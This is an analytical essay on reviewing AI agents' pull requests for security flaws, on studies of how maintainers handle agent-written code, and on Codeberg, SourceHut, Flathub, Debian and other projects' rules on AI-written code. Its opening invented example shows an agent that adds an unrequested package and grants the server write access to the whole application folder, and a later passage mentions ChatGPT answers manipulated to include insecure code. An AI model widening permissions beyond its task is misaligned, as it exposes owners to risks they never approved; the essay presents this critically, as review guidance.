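In an invented example, the owner of the belongings application asks an agent to let people attach a photo to each item. The agent's pull request adds an image-resizing package, allows the server to write anywhere in the application's folder, and contains this function:

```python
def upload_photo(db, request):
    owner = request.form["owner"]
    item = request.form["item"]
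    photo = request.files["photo"]
    photo.save("/tmp/upload.jpg")
    shutil.move("/tmp/upload.jpg", "public/" + photo.filename)
    db.execute("UPDATE items SET photo = ? WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?",
               (photo.filename, owner, item))
```

The function works when one person tries it, and the query uses placeholders, so a reviewer searching for SQL injection finds nothing. A reviewer can start with the questions that are easiest to answer, since a bad answer may make reading the rest unnecessary.

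1. Does anyone need this? Requests from users or an entry in the project's plan would settle it. If photos aren't worth the storage and the risk, the reviewer can close the request without reading any code.
2. Does the request change anything else? The list of changed files shows this. A photo feature has no obvious reason to touch the login page, so the reviewer can ask for such edits in a separate request.
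3. Who can add a photo? The function takes the owner's name from the form, which the user controls, so one person could attach a photo to someone else's item. A test that logs in as one user and submits another's name would confirm the flaw. The server should take the name from the login session.
4. Who can see it? The photo goes into a public folder, where anyone who guesses the address can open it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the owner has promised users. Once the reviewer knows that, opening a photo without logging in settles the question.
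5. What happens to an unusual upload? Every photo passes through the same temporary file, so two people uploading at once could end up with each other's photos. The user's file name also determines where the photo is stored, which could be outside the intended folder. Tests with simultaneous uploads, a hostile file name, an oversized file and a file that isn't an image would settle most of this.
6. Are the package and the permission justified? The reviewer can check whether the project already has a package that resizes images, who publishes the new one, and whether it has known vulnerabilities. To test the permission, the reviewer can restrict the server to the photo folder and see whether the feature still works. The wider permission is dangerous here because a hostile file name could replace part of the program.
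7. Do the tests check the protections? If the reviewer temporarily removes a protection, the matching test should fail. A test that passes either way is no evidence.
8. Can the person who submitted the request explain it? If they only paste in the agent's answer, the reviewer still doesn't know whether anyone has understood the code.

### What people notice

Two of these flaws, the name taken from the form and the shared temporary file, also appeared in a study of professional developers. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 developers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that Gemini's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone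 could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned of one he hadn't thought of.

This isn't a general detection rate, because the participants chose different tasks and nobody reviewed human-written code for comparison. The code was also just an exercise, and one participant said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work. But the interview had just reminded everyone of security, so they might notice even less on an ordinary day. Two successes are too few to support Bappy and colleagues' conclusion that experience didn't predict who did well.

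Developers also tend to trust insecure suggestions. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who manipulated ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often accepted this code, such as hashing with the outdated MD5 method, although security prompts and guidelines made them less likely to do so. Perry and colleagues similarly found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it.

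People may trust a bad change too much even when they think a person wrote it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code correction. They accepted more wrong corrections when the code was complex. Labeling the correction as written by a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect. The experiment measured acceptance of wrong corrections in general, so its results don't show how often people miss vulnerabilities.

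### Agents' security-related pull requests

Two studies from 2026 examined what maintainers did with agents' attempts to improve security, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. Both searched the 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan also used, so they aren't independent of each other. In January, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* identified 1,293 security-related requests, which two of the researchers confirmed by hand. In April, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* identified 675, using different keywords to find them and a Gemini model to confirm them.

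In the January study, maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed security requests, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other requests. Security requests also took longer to close and received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others.

| Agent | Security requests merged | Other requests merged | Median time to close, security | Median time to close, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
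| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |

The overall gap of almost 16 percentage points is much larger than the gap for most agents. Codex, whose requests maintainers usually merged within minutes, supplied about two thirds of the non-security requests but only about a fifth of the security ones. Weighting each agent's gap by its number of security requests gives an average of about 4 points.

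The gap for people is similar. In the same projects, maintainers merged 79.2% of human security requests and 83.5% of other human requests. The study concludes that the drop in acceptance for security work is 3.7 times as large for agents as for people, but the mix of agents seems to explain most of that difference.

Maintainers merged about 85% of both security and other pull requests when the description was 69 words or shorter. When it was longer, they merged 53.4% of the security requests and 60.2% of the others.

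Longer titles and descriptions were also among the clearest signs that maintainers would reject a security request, while security words in the title made little difference. Rejected requests changed an average of 2,720 lines, compared with 1,873 for merged ones. Even so, rejection was hard to predict. The most accurate model was right 71% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "merged".

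The April study ran Semgrep on each project's code before and after the agent's change, and found new warnings in 104 of the 675 requests (15%). Of the 853 warnings, 36% were about inefficient regular expressions, which are search patterns that certain inputs can make extremely slow, 13% were about command injection, and 10% were about path traversal.

Fifteen rejected Copilot pull requests account for 289 of the 306 warnings about regular expressions and 92 of the 110 about command injection. Path traversal warnings were more widespread, and at least 57 of the 87 were in pull requests that maintainers merged.

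Neither study shows that review caught vulnerabilities. The January study didn't measure flaws, so its longer waits and additional comments are at most signs of caution. In the April study, Semgrep had flagged 51 of the 354 merged requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). If reviewers had been turning away the flagged code, the share should have been higher among the rejected requests. This is only weak evidence that review misses flaws, because many warnings may be false and Semgrep may have scanned versions in which reviewers had already had flaws fixed.

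The reasons for rejection don't show that reviewers caught vulnerabilities either. Maintainers gave no explanation for 39% of the rejected requests, and another 12% were closed for inactivity. Bugs or broken existing functions accounted for 10.5% of rejections, poor design for 6% and failed or missing tests for 4%. In four cases (1.8%), maintainers said they distrusted AI-written code. None of the study's 14 categories is specifically for vulnerabilities, although the bugs may include some.

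Many of the agents' requests may have had no careful human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the review history of the same 33,596 requests and found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by AI agents for 23%, and some visible human involvement for 16%. The true share with human involvement is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

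In projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human involvement in similar shares of agent requests (30.1%) and human requests (30.8%). But 26% of the human comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on human requests. Most of the rest counted as human review, a category that includes comments that only say "thanks" or "looks good to me".

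### Large changes and long queues

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored requests. Of the 239, 158 explained why they found such requests harder to approve than human ones. The most common reason, given by 41%, was that the code didn't take account of the rest of the project. Another 29% said it could look right and still be wrong. Large changes or high volume troubled 27%, one of whom wrote that it was "easier to get overwhelmed by sheer volume".

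Only 9.5% mentioned security or related concerns, such as licensing. Reviewers can therefore be more careful with AI-written code without looking much harder for vulnerabilities.

A maintainer with five hours a week for review can spend 30 minutes on each of 10 requests. If agents raise the number to 40, the maintainer can spend seven and a half minutes on each, leave 30 waiting, or choose a few to read closely. The April study found that maintainers were less likely to merge an agent's security request when the project had many other requests open. Overloaded projects may therefore miss useful fixes as well as review code less carefully. No experiment seems to have varied the number of requests and counted the vulnerabilities reviewers missed.

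### Rules for review

According to research that Rahman and colleagues review, open-source policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. MITRE's catalogue rates manual review highly, but its ratings come from an outside survey done in 2014, long before coding agents existed. The newer evidence is mostly about how reviewers behave and doesn't show how many vulnerabilities each rule prevents.

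When a named person is responsible for code, reviewers know whom to question and whom to call on if it breaks. In the survey, 29% chose unclear ownership as a main reason to pause the review of an AI-authored request, compared with 15% for a human one. When deciding how far to trust AI-authored code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and 32% considered the tool's reputation. But a named person can still be dishonest, and the XZ backdoor came from the account of one of the project's maintainers.

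The experiment with 385 participants gives some indirect support for keeping changes small, since complex code led to more mistakes. But a short change can still be complex, and splitting a feature can hide a flaw. If one request stores the photos and a later one makes their folder public, each may look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that part, so the reviewer of the second needs to know about the first.

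Having a second reviewer check sensitive code, such as login checks and permissions, makes sense, but there is little evidence to support requiring it. When survey respondents imagined being unable to verify part of a request in time, 16.5% said they would ask another reviewer if the request was AI-authored, compared with 11% if it was human-authored. That difference may be due to chance, and the survey didn't test whether the second reviewer would find anything. Asking the second reviewer to check something specific, such as who can open a photo, would at least make it harder for each reviewer to assume that the other had checked it.

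Some experimental evidence supports disclosing AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Tang, Chen and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired AI-written code. Those who knew that AI wrote the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that their mental workload rose, and that the study used only short pieces of code in a laboratory. The label made no clear difference in the larger experiment, so disclosure probably helps most when it prompts a particular check.

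Agents shouldn't approve their own work, because models often miss flaws in code they have written, and different models miss many of the same flaws. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also worried that errors would go undetected if AI both wrote and reviewed the code. A rule against self-approval also has to cover the person who started the agent. If a platform only checks that the author and the approver have different accounts, that person can approve the agent's work as if they had no part in it.

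### Should reviewed AI code count as ordinary code?

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61% of respondents wanted more evidence before approving AI-authored code than before approving human code, 28% wanted about the same, and 11% wanted less.

The main argument for treating AI-written and human code alike is that a vulnerability is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, and the same tests can find it. A stricter rule for AI-written code also gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, and it may lead reviewers to approve human code with the same flaws too readily. Those flaws were common in Jost and colleagues' experiment.

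The opposing argument is that reviewers' confidence normally comes partly from trusting the author. When checking difficult logic in human code, 53% of respondents sometimes trusted the author's reasoning, but only 15% would trust an AI's output because it had passed the tests. The most common basis for approving a human-written request was tests that covered the risky behaviour (41%), while for an AI-written request it was the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases (55%). If part of the request remained uncertain, 44% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

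The survey respondents described what they would do. They also answered about human requests first and AI-authored ones second, on the same page, which may have exaggerated the contrast. In the projects that Duma and colleagues studied, people were visibly involved in about the same share of human and AI-authored requests.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happened before the review. A programmer who writes `upload_photo` by hand has to think about each line, however badly, before a reviewer sees it. If the owner submits the agent's version unread, the reviewer is the first person to consider it. The AI-written version then gets less human scrutiny in total, even though both versions have passed the same half-hour review.

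If the owner has read and tested the agent's code and can answer questions about it, there is much less reason to treat it differently from human code. A project could therefore set one standard for all code and ask every contributor to state what they checked and how. A reviewer could verify those checks for `upload_photo` whether a person or an agent wrote it, and commenting only "looks good to me" wouldn't be enough in either case.

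## Why hosting platforms restrict AI-written projects

Maintainers can question each contributor about a change, but the people who run a hosting platform cannot read every project on it, so they can only set rules about what they will host. In the summer of 2026, Codeberg and SourceHut both began to restrict projects based on whether AI wrote the code. Several software distributors and open-source projects made their own rules, and most gave reasons other than security.

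### Codeberg's clause

Codeberg's members voted on two motions about AI. In the first, they promised that Codeberg would never use hosted code or user data to train AI models. The second, which Codeberg said was more controversial, changed the terms of use to exclude projects written mostly by AI. It passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, in a ballot that closed on 22 July 2026. About half of the active members took part.

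The new clause covers projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools and lists Claude and OpenAI Codex as examples. Codeberg gives two reasons in the clause. One is that such projects have an unclear copyright status. Public projects on Codeberg must carry a free licence, and an owner can't confidently license code if nobody knows who holds the rights to it.

Codeberg's other reason is that these projects have "little safeguards" against harmful code. It doesn't claim here that AI-written code is harmful more often than human code. Borisov summarises the reason as a lack of safeguards in the AI tools, but Codeberg's wording refers to the projects. The difference matters because a project's owner could add tests and a second reviewer, while only an AI company can change how its model behaves.

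Press accounts disagree about whether adding such checks would make a project acceptable. Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) reports that the ban applies to AI-written code "lacking human oversight". The clause has no such condition, so reviewing the code doesn't exempt a project. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) more accurately notes that the word "mostly" lets a human-led project accept the occasional AI-written contribution. That exception depends on how much of the code AI wrote, not on whether anyone checked it.

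### Codeberg's announcement

In the announcement accompanying the result, Codeberg bases its argument mainly on money, workload and the effect on collaboration. It does not mention security flaws or harmful code.

A type of drive that Codeberg bought for €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. Some projects with one developer and almost no users use at least as much storage and computing as the largest community projects, because they run heavy automated builds and tests and often publish large release files. Codeberg pays for all this with donations. The announcement doesn't say how much of Codeberg's capacity AI-written projects use, so outsiders can't judge how much the ban will save.

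Some of Codeberg's other problems will remain whichever projects it hosts. AI companies' crawlers collect training data by loading every page of the site, including each file at every point in its history, which slows the service and takes up administrators' time. They will presumably keep doing this to collect the human-written code. Codeberg is also too small for its terms of use to lower the price of drives.

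Codeberg argues that people who can generate a tool for themselves have less reason to improve a shared one, which results in more public code that nobody maintains. Maintainers also spend a lot of time on low-effort AI-written contributions, which makes volunteering less rewarding. A third complaint is "license laundering", in which a model reproduces code from its training data without the licence that required people to share their changes.

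Codeberg also published informal guidance on which projects the new rule affects:

| Unlikely to be affected | Discouraged but probably tolerated | Possibly no longer welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with an active community that maintains them | Side projects and experiments that use few resources | Projects that agents create autonomously |
| Projects with a long history from before language models | Specialised tools and scripts unlikely to attract a community anyway | Projects written and maintained with heavy use of AI |
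| Projects that accepted some AI-written contributions but otherwise use little AI | | Projects that use far more resources than their contributors could have needed by hand |

The last group also includes AI-written tools for using AI, and people who send AI-written contributions to projects that forbid them.

Codeberg's guidance doesn't depend on whether the code is secure. Codeberg would probably tolerate a vibe-coded version of the belongings application with the unrepaired `find_items` if it were a small side project shared with ten friends. A large program written by agents would be less welcome, even if it had thorough security tests and a machine-checked proof. An active community may make a project safer, since more people could notice a flaw, but Codeberg doesn't give that as its reason for favouring projects that have one.

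### SourceHut's wider ban

SourceHut, a smaller hosting platform, followed in August 2026. Its staff decided this after a discussion with users and gave two weeks' notice before the new terms took effect for new projects on 10 September.

SourceHut avoids the question of what "mostly" means by prohibiting any original content written with generative AI, including bug reports and emails. The ban also covers software that has AI features or helps people use AI. SourceHut discourages developers from privately asking a model to review their work or look for security problems, but allows it as long as they then write the code themselves.

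The rule applies only to "original" projects, so SourceHut still allows copies of projects with looser AI rules. Someone who works on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, can keep a personal copy there. The kernel project itself couldn't use SourceHut as its main home because the kernel has what SourceHut calls a "liberal LLM policy". Existing projects that contain AI-written code can stay if they stop using AI for future work. Those that want to keep using it have to move, but SourceHut has set no deadline and offers to help.

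Like Codeberg, SourceHut says that vibe-coded projects tend to have wasteful automated builds, large codebases and frequent commits, and that their owners often abandon them. But it says its reasons are "more about politics and ethics than anything else". Its biggest concern is the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate. It also objects to AI companies' use of open-source code without regard for the licences, to AI's effect on workers, and to governments' use of AI for surveillance and deportation.

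Security comes up only as a point in AI's favour. SourceHut acknowledges that language models find real bugs, including security bugs, and that open-source software has become more robust as a result. Its rule lets developers use a model to find a vulnerability, but they must write the fix by hand.

### GitHub's rules on malware

GitHub's acceptable use policies have no rule about AI authorship. They prohibit content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns that are already causing harm, for example, when someone uses the site to deliver malicious programs or control hacked computers. The rule does not cover tools that had a legitimate purpose before someone abused them, which protects much security research.

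No matter who wrote the code, these rules would prohibit a backdoor that an attacker was using but allow the accidental flaw in `find_items`. Their weakness is that platforms may not enforce them until the code has hurt someone. Package registries have a similar problem, since they removed the malware in Churilov's study only after someone had published it.

GitHub also deals with excessive resource use regardless of who wrote the code. It can slow down or suspend accounts that use far more bandwidth than comparable ones, and after giving notice, it can delete projects that put undue strain on its servers.

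Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot through it, so it has a commercial reason not to restrict AI-written projects. That doesn't make GitHub's malware rule a bad one. Codeberg probably had a similar rule before the vote, because its new clause refers to an existing provision on harmful code.

### Flathub's ban and its reversal

Flathub distributes Linux applications, and volunteers review each one before it appears in the catalogue. They therefore have to review every AI-written submission, whereas a hosting platform only has to store it.

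Linuxiac's *Flathub Now Rejects AI-Assisted Apps and Submissions* reports that Flathub's earlier rule targeted low-quality AI submissions. In late May 2026, Flathub replaced it with a ban on all applications containing AI-generated or AI-assisted material, with possible exceptions for mature, well-maintained projects. In an explanation reproduced by GamingOnLinux (2026), Flathub developer Bart Piotrowski described AI in software as inevitable and potentially useful. He had hoped for more applications whose developers did more than prompt an agent, but he wrote that he was tired and had a growing number of unpleasant exchanges with submitters who felt entitled to acceptance.

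A Flathub reviewer gave a fuller justification in the forum thread *What counts as "AI Slop"?*. The reviewer argued that an application that works for its author isn't ready for the public, because the author also has to deal with users' problems and update the application's dependencies for years. This is partly a security argument, although the reviewer didn't present it as one, because those updates bring users fixes for known vulnerabilities and an abandoned application stops receiving them.

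The developer Evangelos Paterakis looked up 120 projects that Flathub had rejected with the label "AI Slop" and found that 88 (73%) were no longer in active development. Sneddon (2026), in *Flathub's AI slop ban looks like it was the right call*, treats this as support for the ban, but admits that the count wasn't rigorous and that people also abandon hobby projects made without AI. Rejection may also have caused some of the abandonment, since a developer who can't reach users has less reason to continue. Counting how many rejected human-written applications were abandoned would help separate these explanations.

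The ban lasted just over four months. In October, Flathub began accepting AI-generated material if submitters disclose which parts contain it and roughly how much, according to Linuxiac's *Flathub Reverses AI-Generated App Ban, Now Requires Disclosure* (2026). Reviewers can still reject an application because of the amount of AI material, its quality, or the difficulty of reviewing and maintaining it. Submitters who hide AI use risk rejection, and repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban.

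Flathub's one remaining absolute ban is on AI-written text in an application's manifest, the file that determines how Flathub builds and packages the application. Linuxiac doesn't report Flathub's reason, but strictness is sensible here because whoever controls the build can change what every user installs. The manifest is also usually short, so writing it by hand takes little effort.

F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android applications, inspects an application's source code to confirm that it is free software and builds the application from the published source, according to its *Inclusion Policy*. F-Droid had no policy on AI when someone proposed, in *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*, that it adopt Debian's as a stopgap so that work would not stall for lack of a rule.

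### Projects that accept or refuse AI contributions

The Linux distribution Debian voted in August 2026 on eight proposals about AI-written contributions, ranging from a complete ban to acceptance under the existing rules. Voters ranked the options, and the winner was the one that beat every other option head-to-head.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, beating the ban by 287 votes to 115. The ban needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" because it would have changed Debian's Social Contract, one of its founding documents, but it lost to "none of the above" by 144 votes to 257.

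Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. All contributions have to meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance, and contributors must understand, review and test AI-written material before submitting it. Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. A stricter proposal, which lost to the winner by 203 votes to 148, asked contributors to disclose substantial AI use and to vouch explicitly for the security of their work. The winning text mentions security mainly to stop people from giving confidential reports about unfixed bugs to outside AI services.

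The failed ban would have affected Debian's users less than its name suggests. It would have covered packaging, translations and Debian's own tools, but not the programs that Debian packages from other projects, so Debian would have continued to distribute AI-written code from those projects.

Other projects do refuse AI-written contributions. The website Open Source Says No listed 22 of them in November 2026, including the browser engine Servo, the programming language Zig and the operating system Redox. Their reasons vary. According to The Libre News, one of Servo's is that companies use AI to weaken workers' position and justify layoffs. Servo's policy has also cited security, which is unusual among these rules. Its argument is that code that appears to work can still have unknown security problems, which are serious in a browser engine because it has to open hostile web pages.

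QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, declines AI-written contributions because of copyright. Contributors must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and the law on AI output is unsettled. A QEMU developer noted in a May 2026 message, which a reader quoted under GamingOnLinux's report, that projects accepting such code had so far avoided serious legal trouble. The Apache Software Foundation doesn't ban AI-written code, but addresses the same concern by reviewing the terms of individual AI tools to see who owns the output. Those terms settle the user's rights with the AI company, but they don't resolve claims from a programmer whose code the model may have copied.

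The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted work. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, has told critics of this to start their own version or leave, according to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*. The article supports both the kernel's choice and Codeberg's, on the grounds that kernel reviewers tend to catch bad AI patches quickly. This is plausible for such a heavily reviewed project, but the article doesn't count the patches they caught or missed.

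Making an AI policy can drive away some of a project's reviewers. GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux, discussed a project-wide AI policy in autumn 2026 until its proposer withdrew it. Day (2026) reports in *On the AI RFC* that several volunteers, including the proposer, then stepped back from GNOME. Day, the interim director of the GNOME Foundation, had asked the project to consider the effect on corporate support, and some contributors took this as putting companies before volunteers. Day replied that the comment was a personal opinion and that GNOME's volunteers matter at least as much as its sponsors.

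The main rules compare as follows:

| | What it restricts | Is security a stated reason? | Does review change the outcome? | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeberg | Projects mostly written by AI | Yes in the terms, no in the announcement | No | Moderators decide case by case, without automatic scanning |
| SourceHut | All original content written with AI, and software for using AI | No | No | Honour system, with suspension for deception |
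| GitHub | Malware and attacks, whoever wrote the code | Yes | No, content and use decide | Removal of content, suspension of accounts |
| Flathub, since October | Undisclosed AI material, and any AI text in manifests | No | Yes, except for manifests | Volunteers review each submission |
| Debian | AI-assisted contributions that nobody has reviewed | Hardly | Yes, the contributor must review | Each contributor is responsible |
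| Servo | All AI-written contributions | Yes, among others | No | Maintainers reject the contribution |

### Disputes over "mostly" and over detection

Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, accepts that Codeberg may run its platform as it likes but thinks it chose the wrong rule. He argues that Codeberg should prohibit all AI if it wants none, or write rules against spam and wasted resources if those are the problem. The word "mostly" in the rule does neither, and leaves the real policy to moderators and to a community that seems to want a stricter rule than the written one. Ronacher expects developers in the middle to leave.

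The word is hard to apply even when everyone is honest. Suppose a programmer writes a 3,000-line program by hand and has an agent write 10,000 lines of tests for it. By line count, the project is mostly AI-written, and a moderator who applied the clause literally would remove it, even though a person wrote everything that users will run.

Codeberg's guidance would probably spare this project, but Codeberg calls it informal, which gives the project's owner little certainty. Codeberg also had a rule of the kind Ronacher prefers. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no fixed quotas but reserves the right to refuse service to projects that use resources unreasonably. Codeberg could have applied this rule to the one-person projects that strain its servers, whether or not AI wrote them.

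At least one project, the Helium web browser, has left Codeberg. It removed its copies from the platform in August, according to *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026). Codeberg had also banned cryptocurrency projects, so Helium's departure isn't a clean test of Ronacher's prediction.

Platforms and developers also disagree about how much of a project AI wrote. In the forum thread *Some questions about LLMs*, a developer complained that Flathub had rejected a download manager as AI slop, and said that AI had only reviewed the code and suggested improvements. A Flathub reviewer listed signs that it had done much more: about 80,000 lines of Rust code since April, support for two complicated network protocols added on a single day, long commit messages mixed with very short ones, dashes typical of AI text, and no notes about unfinished work.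 The developer answered that a big commit contained earlier work, that a free AI agent had written the comments, and that the notes had existed but were now out of date.

The reviewer was right that AI had done more than make suggestions, since the developer admitted that AI had written the comments. But the thread doesn't show who wrote most of the code, and several of the signs are weak evidence. Careful programmers also write detailed commit messages and clear up their notes, and anyone hiding AI use can easily remove dashes. Horikawa and colleagues' automatic detectors relied on similar clues, and most of their alarms were false.

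Suspicion also affects people who write their code by hand. The developer who started the thread about AI slop had spent two or three months on an application and wanted to merge its messy commit history into one clean commit before submitting it, but feared that this would look like AI output. The reviewer advised leaving the mistakes visible because they show how the program came about.

Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, answers the charge that nobody can enforce bans by arguing that their purpose is to shape social norms. The sponsors of Debian's ban likewise called it a statement of intent and trusted contributors to follow it in good faith. SourceHut relies on users to be honest about AI, as it already does when it lets them choose what they pay without proof of income. Users who hide their AI use risk losing their accounts, so most people who want to use AI have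 good reason to host their projects elsewhere.

This answer works for a community that wants to decide what kind of place it is. It is less convincing as a security measure, because a norm mostly influences people already inclined to be honest and careful. A developer who reads every line an AI agent writes, discloses its use and tests the result has to leave Codeberg or SourceHut, while someone who hides unread AI code may stay for years.

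Such a developer has other options. Codeberg's software, Forgejo, is free for anyone to run, and SourceHut suggests it to people who have to move. Codeberg is a donation-funded association and doesn't owe everybody storage. Flathub's old ban was harder to avoid for developers who wanted to reach its users. Open Source For You's *Flathub Bans AI Submissions Across Flatpak Repos* (2026) reports the objection that the ban fell hardest on open-source developers. Nobody outside a company can inspect its closed-source application for AI-written code, so a rule based on inspection penalises developers who publish their code.

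### Would these rules make software safer?

A ban on AI-written projects makes a platform's code safer on average only if the banned projects have more flaws than the rest. The evidence on that is mixed, since AI-written code did worse than human code in some controlled comparisons but not in most studies of public repositories.

Even a clear difference in security between AI-written and human code would have a limited effect. For example, a hypothetical platform hosts 700 human-written projects, 30% of which have a serious vulnerability, and 300 AI-written projects, 40% of which do.

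| What happens | Projects left | With a serious vulnerability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| Half of the AI-written projects leave | 850 | 270 | 32% |
| All AI-written projects leave | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| All stay, and owners repair half of the vulnerable ones | 1,000 | 165 | 17% |

A complete ban that everyone obeys lowers the share of projects with serious vulnerabilities by 3 percentage points, but it also removes 180 projects that had none. The 120 vulnerable projects it removes can reappear on another platform, where their users are no safer. Security checks on every project would achieve far more, but someone would have to do the checks and repairs, and Codeberg's volunteers can't do that for everything they host. A rule about authorship requires much less work from them.

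The ban would be easier to justify if the security gap between AI-written and human-written projects were much larger among applications that nobody has reviewed, which are the ones Codeberg most wants to discourage. Deng and colleagues' audit can't show whether the gap is larger there, because it included no human-written applications for comparison.

A single project's rules may do more, because they apply when someone is deciding whether to accept a particular piece of code. Debian requires contributors to understand and test AI-written work, which directly addresses the missing step. This can prevent vulnerabilities if people look for them, but the studies of code review give little reason to assume that they do. Flathub's disclosure rule could help its reviewers decide where to look, if they have time to review the code.

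The ban at stb, a popular set of small C libraries, could make software less safe. Its maintainers refuse AI-written code and also bug reports that AI has reviewed or analysed. Models have recently found many serious memory errors in C programs, so applying this rule strictly would mean rejecting some useful warnings. SourceHut's users, by contrast, can act on what a model finds.

Rules about AI are unlikely to stop deliberate harm, because an attacker willing to publish a backdoor would also break those rules or lie about who wrote the code. SourceHut relies on an honour system, so an attacker there would simply not disclose the use of AI. F-Droid's practice of building applications from published source helps more, because it makes it harder to hide harmful code in a finished program whose public source looks clean. A build from the public repository would have left out the instructions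 that activated the XZ backdoor, but this practice would not stop a backdoor in the published source itself.

Codeberg's clause could still help its moderators remove a suspicious project that agents had obviously produced in bulk, because they wouldn't first have to prove it was malicious. But they would have to come across the project, and Codeberg has said it won't spend significant time or resources scanning for AI-written projects.
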